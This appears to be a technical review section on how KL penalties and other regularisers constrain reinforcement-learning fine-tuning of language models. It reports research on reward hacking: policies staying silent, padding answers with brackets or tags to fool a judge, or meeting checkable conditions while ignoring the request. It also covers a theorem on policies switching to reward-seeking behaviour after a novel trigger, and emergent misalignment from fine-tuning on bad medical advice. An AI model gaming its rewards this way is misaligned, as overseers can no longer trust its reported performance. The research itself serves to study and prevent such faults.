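A KL penalty would be most reassuring if the reference were a policy that people trusted. The reference is usually a model trained to predict what people write, and a policy can be close to that model without being close to the people. Suppose a careful tutor never insults a student, a model of the tutor does so 1% of the time, and the trained policy behaves exactly like the model. The policy's divergence from the model is zero and the tutor's is about 0.01, but the policy's divergence from the tutor is infinite because the policy sometimes does something the tutor never does.

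In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove that the gap can allow much worse behaviour. Their reference is an ideal Bayesian predictor, which assigns weight to every hypothesis about the tutor that a computer program could express, with more weight on shorter programs. Suppose its data are the tutor's answers to a million sums, none of them in Roman numerals. These data perfectly fit both the hypothesis that the tutor always calculates and the hypothesis that the tutor calculates until the first sum in Roman numerals and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. More ordinary sums can't separate the two. If the second program is 10 bits longer, it gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the first.

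A policy can therefore calculate until a Roman numeral appears and follow the second hypothesis from then on. With only these two hypotheses, its total divergence from the predictor is at most $\ln 1{,}025$, or about 6.9, however long it continues, because a few surprising answers raise the probability that the predictor assigns to more of them.

The theorem generalises this example. Let $\xi$ be the predictor, $U$ the reward to maximise, $E$ an event that has never happened before, and $v$ any value below the best achievable one. Once $E$ happens, there is a policy that earns more than $v$ with a divergence, in bits, of at most

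$$K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(\text{history})\big)+c,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies something and $c$ is a small constant. (The published bound is looser by a constant factor.) The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They assume that a nearly maximal reward is itself a sign of danger, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward.

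They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral 8x7B. One copy played a student, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning played the teacher. The policy earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the policy's total divergence from it over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), depending on the run.

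With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less reliably. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching above the trained policy's 89% of the time with the 20-nat budget and 85% of the time with the 10-nat budget.

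A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference does in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the policy was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, they allowed less divergence per token, but the silences became no less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent. A low divergence per token therefore does not rule out a lasting change in behaviour.

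The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch to a simple behaviour that people rarely show with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the theory's further claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian predictors. Cohen and colleagues don't recommend replacing KL with another distance. They prove that a limit on total variation, which measures the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes, would do worse even with a perfectly trusted reference.

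Their alternative is a more cautious reference that keeps several plausible hypotheses about the tutor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one hypothesis assigns probability 0.9 to the answer "6" and 0.1 to "5", and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the reference assigns 0.6 and 0.1 and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. In the Roman numeral example, one hypothesis rules out the switch, so the reference gives it probability zero. If the true tutor is among the hypotheses, a policy close to this reference is at least as close to the tutor. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a language model.

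### Reinforcement learning stays close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning also tends somewhat to keep a model near its starting point even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use without a KL penalty, once with GRPO and once with supervised fine-tuning. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their scores on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models showed much more *forgetting*, as researchers call such losses.

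To find the cause, they built a small task in which a network had to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit was a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. The network had also learned to recognise clothes, so they could measure how much of that it forgot. Its divergence from the original network on the digits predicted the forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains), compared with 0.71 in the language models. They also calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

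The source of the training answers seems to explain the difference. A simple algorithm that reinforced only the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. A method that trained on other models' answers, including wrong ones as examples to avoid, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. In the running arithmetic example, where the model initially calculates 10% of the time and copies 30%, that policy calculates 25% of the time and copies 75%. Its divergence from the starting model is 0.92, compared with 2.30 for a policy that always calculates. Staying close to the starting model therefore preserves both old abilities and the copying. The idealised conditions matter because the simplest gradient update increased the ratio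 of copying to calculating in this example, while under the theorem it stays at three to one.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker link between forgetting and divergence. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

### Flat solutions and accurate rewards

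A KL penalty limits useful learning as well as reward hacking, and developers disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without the penalty, while Kimi K2 kept it. They propose letting the policy move any distance from the starting model, but steering it towards answers that the reward model scores accurately.

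Their argument starts from the idea that nearly identical answers should have nearly identical quality. If a few odd brackets raise an answer's reward sharply, the reward model is probably wrong about it. A standard reward model predicts that people will choose answer 1 over answer 2 with probability $\sigma(R_1-R_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most $m$, and the model's rewards differ by more than $K$, which is larger than $m$. If the policy produces such pairs with probability $P$, the reward model's excess error is at least

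$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(m)\big)^2P.$$

With $K=3$, $m=0.2$ and $P=10\%$, the excess is at least 0.03. It falls as such pairs become rarer.

When the reward changes steeply between similar answers, the optimum tends to be *sharp*, meaning that a small change in the weights lowers the reward a lot. At a *flat* optimum, the same change barely affects the reward. Ackermann and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, $\|\nabla J\|^2$, from the expected reward $J$. The proof linking flat optima to smooth rewards assumes that actions are continuous, although words are discrete, and that there is a sensible measure of how similar two answers are. Steepness implies that the reward is inaccurate, but a flat reward can also be inaccurate.

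Computing the effect of this penalty exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. A finite difference avoids them. For weights $\phi$ and a small step $\varepsilon$,

$$\frac{\nabla J\big(\phi+\varepsilon\nabla J(\phi)\big)-\nabla J(\phi)}{\varepsilon}\approx\tfrac12\nabla\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2.$$

For a single weight with $J=-2\phi^2$, the gradient at $\phi=1$ is −4. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the shifted weight is 0.96 and its gradient is −3.84. Dividing the change in gradient by $\varepsilon$ gives an estimate of 0.16/0.01 = 16, which is exact in this example. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the same sampled answers for both gradients. In their mathematics runs, the penalty lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent sampling the answers.

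They argue that resetting the reference, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, has a similar effect. In the exact solution, five rounds at $\beta=1$ with a reset after each give the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.2$, so resets should be no better than a weaker penalty. But on a summarisation task, resets raised the rate at which a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty weight matched that. Within each round, the gradient was steep at first and shrank after the reward levelled off, and the sharpness and the reward model's error fell with it. Training past that point seems to move the model to a flatter region, from which the next round starts.

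Experiments in three settings compared the explicit penalty with a KL penalty, all using Qwen 2.5 models. The first setting used a learned reward model for general instructions and measured how often the answers beat reference answers. The other two measured accuracy on GSM8K. One used an exact check as the reward, and the other used a small language model that graded each answer against the solution.

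| Reward | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Exact check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
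| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row, and its lead was largest where the reward was easiest to fool. Without a penalty, models earned reward from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The exact check also rewarded correct formatting, and models trained without a penalty focused on those easy points at the expense of accuracy. These models are small, however, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could cause reward hacking if a reward had a broad, flat region of wrong answers.

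### Keeping updates in trusted directions

That warning matters for any method that looks only at steepness. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a preliminary study from May, restrict the direction of the updates instead. They first train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of the change in each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient $G$ that lies along those directions:

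$$G_{\parallel}=U\Lambda U^{\top}G.$$

The columns of $U$ are the trusted directions, and $\Lambda$ weights them by how much each contributed to the clean training. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the only trusted direction is the first axis, the update uses (3, 0).

The idea came from comparing a clean run with one in which the model learned to hack. Between steps 20 and 80, the leading direction of change stayed fairly constant in the clean run, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 (1 means no change in direction). In the hacking run, the similarity was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

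Deng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B Instruct on mathematics prompts that contained a loophole, and measured its true reward on prompts without one. Every run included a weak KL penalty. Sharpness-aware minimisation is another method for finding flat solutions.

| Method | Best true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
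| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The gradient penalty only delayed the collapse here, which tempers the more favorable results in the paper that proposed it. A loophole that works on every prompt may well be a flat solution, which a penalty on steep gradients would do little to discourage. The projected runs held up, but they had the advantage of clean examples, and some of the delay could come from slower learning, because projection shrinks each update. The experiment also tested only one model and one kind of loophole.

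### A reward calibrated against the reference model

The reference model can also show what a normal answer looks like. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use it this way for requests with extra conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Models can meet the condition but ignore the request. Asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, one trained model replied only "config". Large models do this too. Told to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote little more than "0 1 2 3 4". Language-model judges rated that answer 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.3 for its answer without the condition.

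By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer $y$ given a request $x$ and a condition $c$ is proportional to $p(c|x,y)\,p(y|x)$. The program checks only the first factor. Yoon and colleagues estimate the second with $\ell$, the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives the answer when it sees the request without the condition. Before training, they also have the reference model answer each prompt with the condition and without it, and score both answers in the same way, which gives $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the share of conditions met, the reward is normally

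$$r=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0,\\ v+0.1\ \ (\text{or } 0 \text{ if } v=0) & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1,\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1.\end{cases}$$

With $\ell_0=-1.8$ and $\ell_1=-0.9$, an answer that meets every condition earns a reward of 1 at a log-likelihood of −5, 1.1 at −1.2 and 0 at −0.4. The upper limit guards against repetitive text, which is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded high likelihood, Qwen3-1.7B's answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, became repetitive, and fell in quality from 3.98 to 1.91.

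Across five model settings with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary RLVR raised the share of prompts whose conditions the model met from 27.0% to 44.9%, but lowered average quality from 4.5 to 3.0. The calibrated reward, CALIF, raised the share to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.6, so part of the gain under ordinary RLVR evidently came from the model neglecting the request.

Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well as CALIF. For Qwen3-1.7B, Yoon and colleagues had to raise the penalty's weight to 0.05 to restore quality to the original 3.98, and the model then met the conditions on 23.0% of prompts, barely more than the 22.2% before training. CALIF reached 28.8% at a quality of 4.01 with a KL weight of 0.001. Even without a KL penalty, it improved on the original model and largely preserved quality. Both methods use the same reference model, but a KL penalty discourages every departure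 from it, including those needed to meet the conditions, while CALIF checks only whether the answer still suits the request. In this respect CALIF resembles consistency training, with the request alone as the clean prompt.

### When the simpler solution is the worse one

Flatness and small weight changes are useful guides only if they favour the intended behaviour. In work on emergent misalignment, they favoured a different one. In the forum post *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, to train a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

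Researchers tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. When a sixth of the examples were bad, the model still became generally misaligned. With one bad example to twelve good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Adding a KL penalty on non-medical prompts, which kept the model's answers there close to the original model's, did work. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

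Turner and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions for three sizes of weight change, from a single added vector upwards:

- *Loss and norm.* The general solution fitted the medical training data better, with a smaller change to the weights. Even when they rescaled each narrow solution to its best size, its loss stayed higher.
- *Stability.* When they added random noise to the learned weights, the narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.
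- *Continued training.* When they removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and trained further, it became generally misaligned.

A model that gives bad answers on every subject can fit the medical data better than one that gives them only on medical questions. In a reply under the post, one of the researchers suggests that this is because the narrow model has to detect whether a question is medical, and incurs a large loss whenever it fails to. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on 95% of the questions and 0.01 on the rest, which it fails to recognise as medical. Its average probability is slightly higher, but its average loss is 0.28. This explanation is a hypothesis, and other readers doubted that a model would fail to recognise medical questions so often.

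These measurements suggest that regularisers that usually seem to favour the same solution can favour different ones. The general solution had about twice the KL divergence from the original model, even on medical questions, yet it needed a smaller change to the weights and tolerated noise better. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, would therefore favour general misalignment, and a preference for flat solutions probably would too. The KL penalty favoured the narrow solution, but when the penalty was weak, some models looked free of general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the learned weights.

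Emergent misalignment also occurs outside supervised training. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it after reinforcement learning of reasoning models, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure it at once, but when the researchers evened out the lengths of the responses, the models could again switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned. None of this work repeated the loss and stability measurements under reinforcement learning, so those measurements are only suggestive about it.

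### Which faults each kind of constraint can remove

A KL penalty can discourage solutions that satisfy every consistency check, such as answering 0 to every question. If the reference model answers 0 only 1% of the time, always answering 0 gives a divergence of 4.6 per question. At $\beta=0.2$ the penalty is then 0.92, nearly the whole reward of 1 for agreement. At the much smaller weights common in practice, the penalty is negligible, which fits He and colleagues' finding that tuning it did not reliably prevent collapse. A KL penalty can also protect behaviour on subjects that no consistency rule covers, as it did for the non-medical questions. A gradient penalty can discourage tricks that nobody has thought of, provided they depend on a steep error in the reward.

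Neither the KL penalty nor the gradient penalty does much to change a habit that the model had from the start and that earns an accurate reward. When a model copies a correct suggestion, for example, the reward contains no error for a gradient penalty to help it avoid, and the KL penalty preserves the copying. A KL penalty also tends to keep an overconfident starting model overconfident. Correcting overconfidence requires a reward that compares confidence with results, and detecting copying requires a prompt with a different suggestion.

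The two kinds of constraint can be combined, and the formula for the exact solution shows how they balance. In the arithmetic example, if a consistency check takes 0.5 off the reward for copying, the odds of calculating over copying are multiplied by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.2$, the odds rise from 1:3 to about 4:1. At $\beta=1$, they rise only to 0.55:1, so the model would still copy more often than it calculates.
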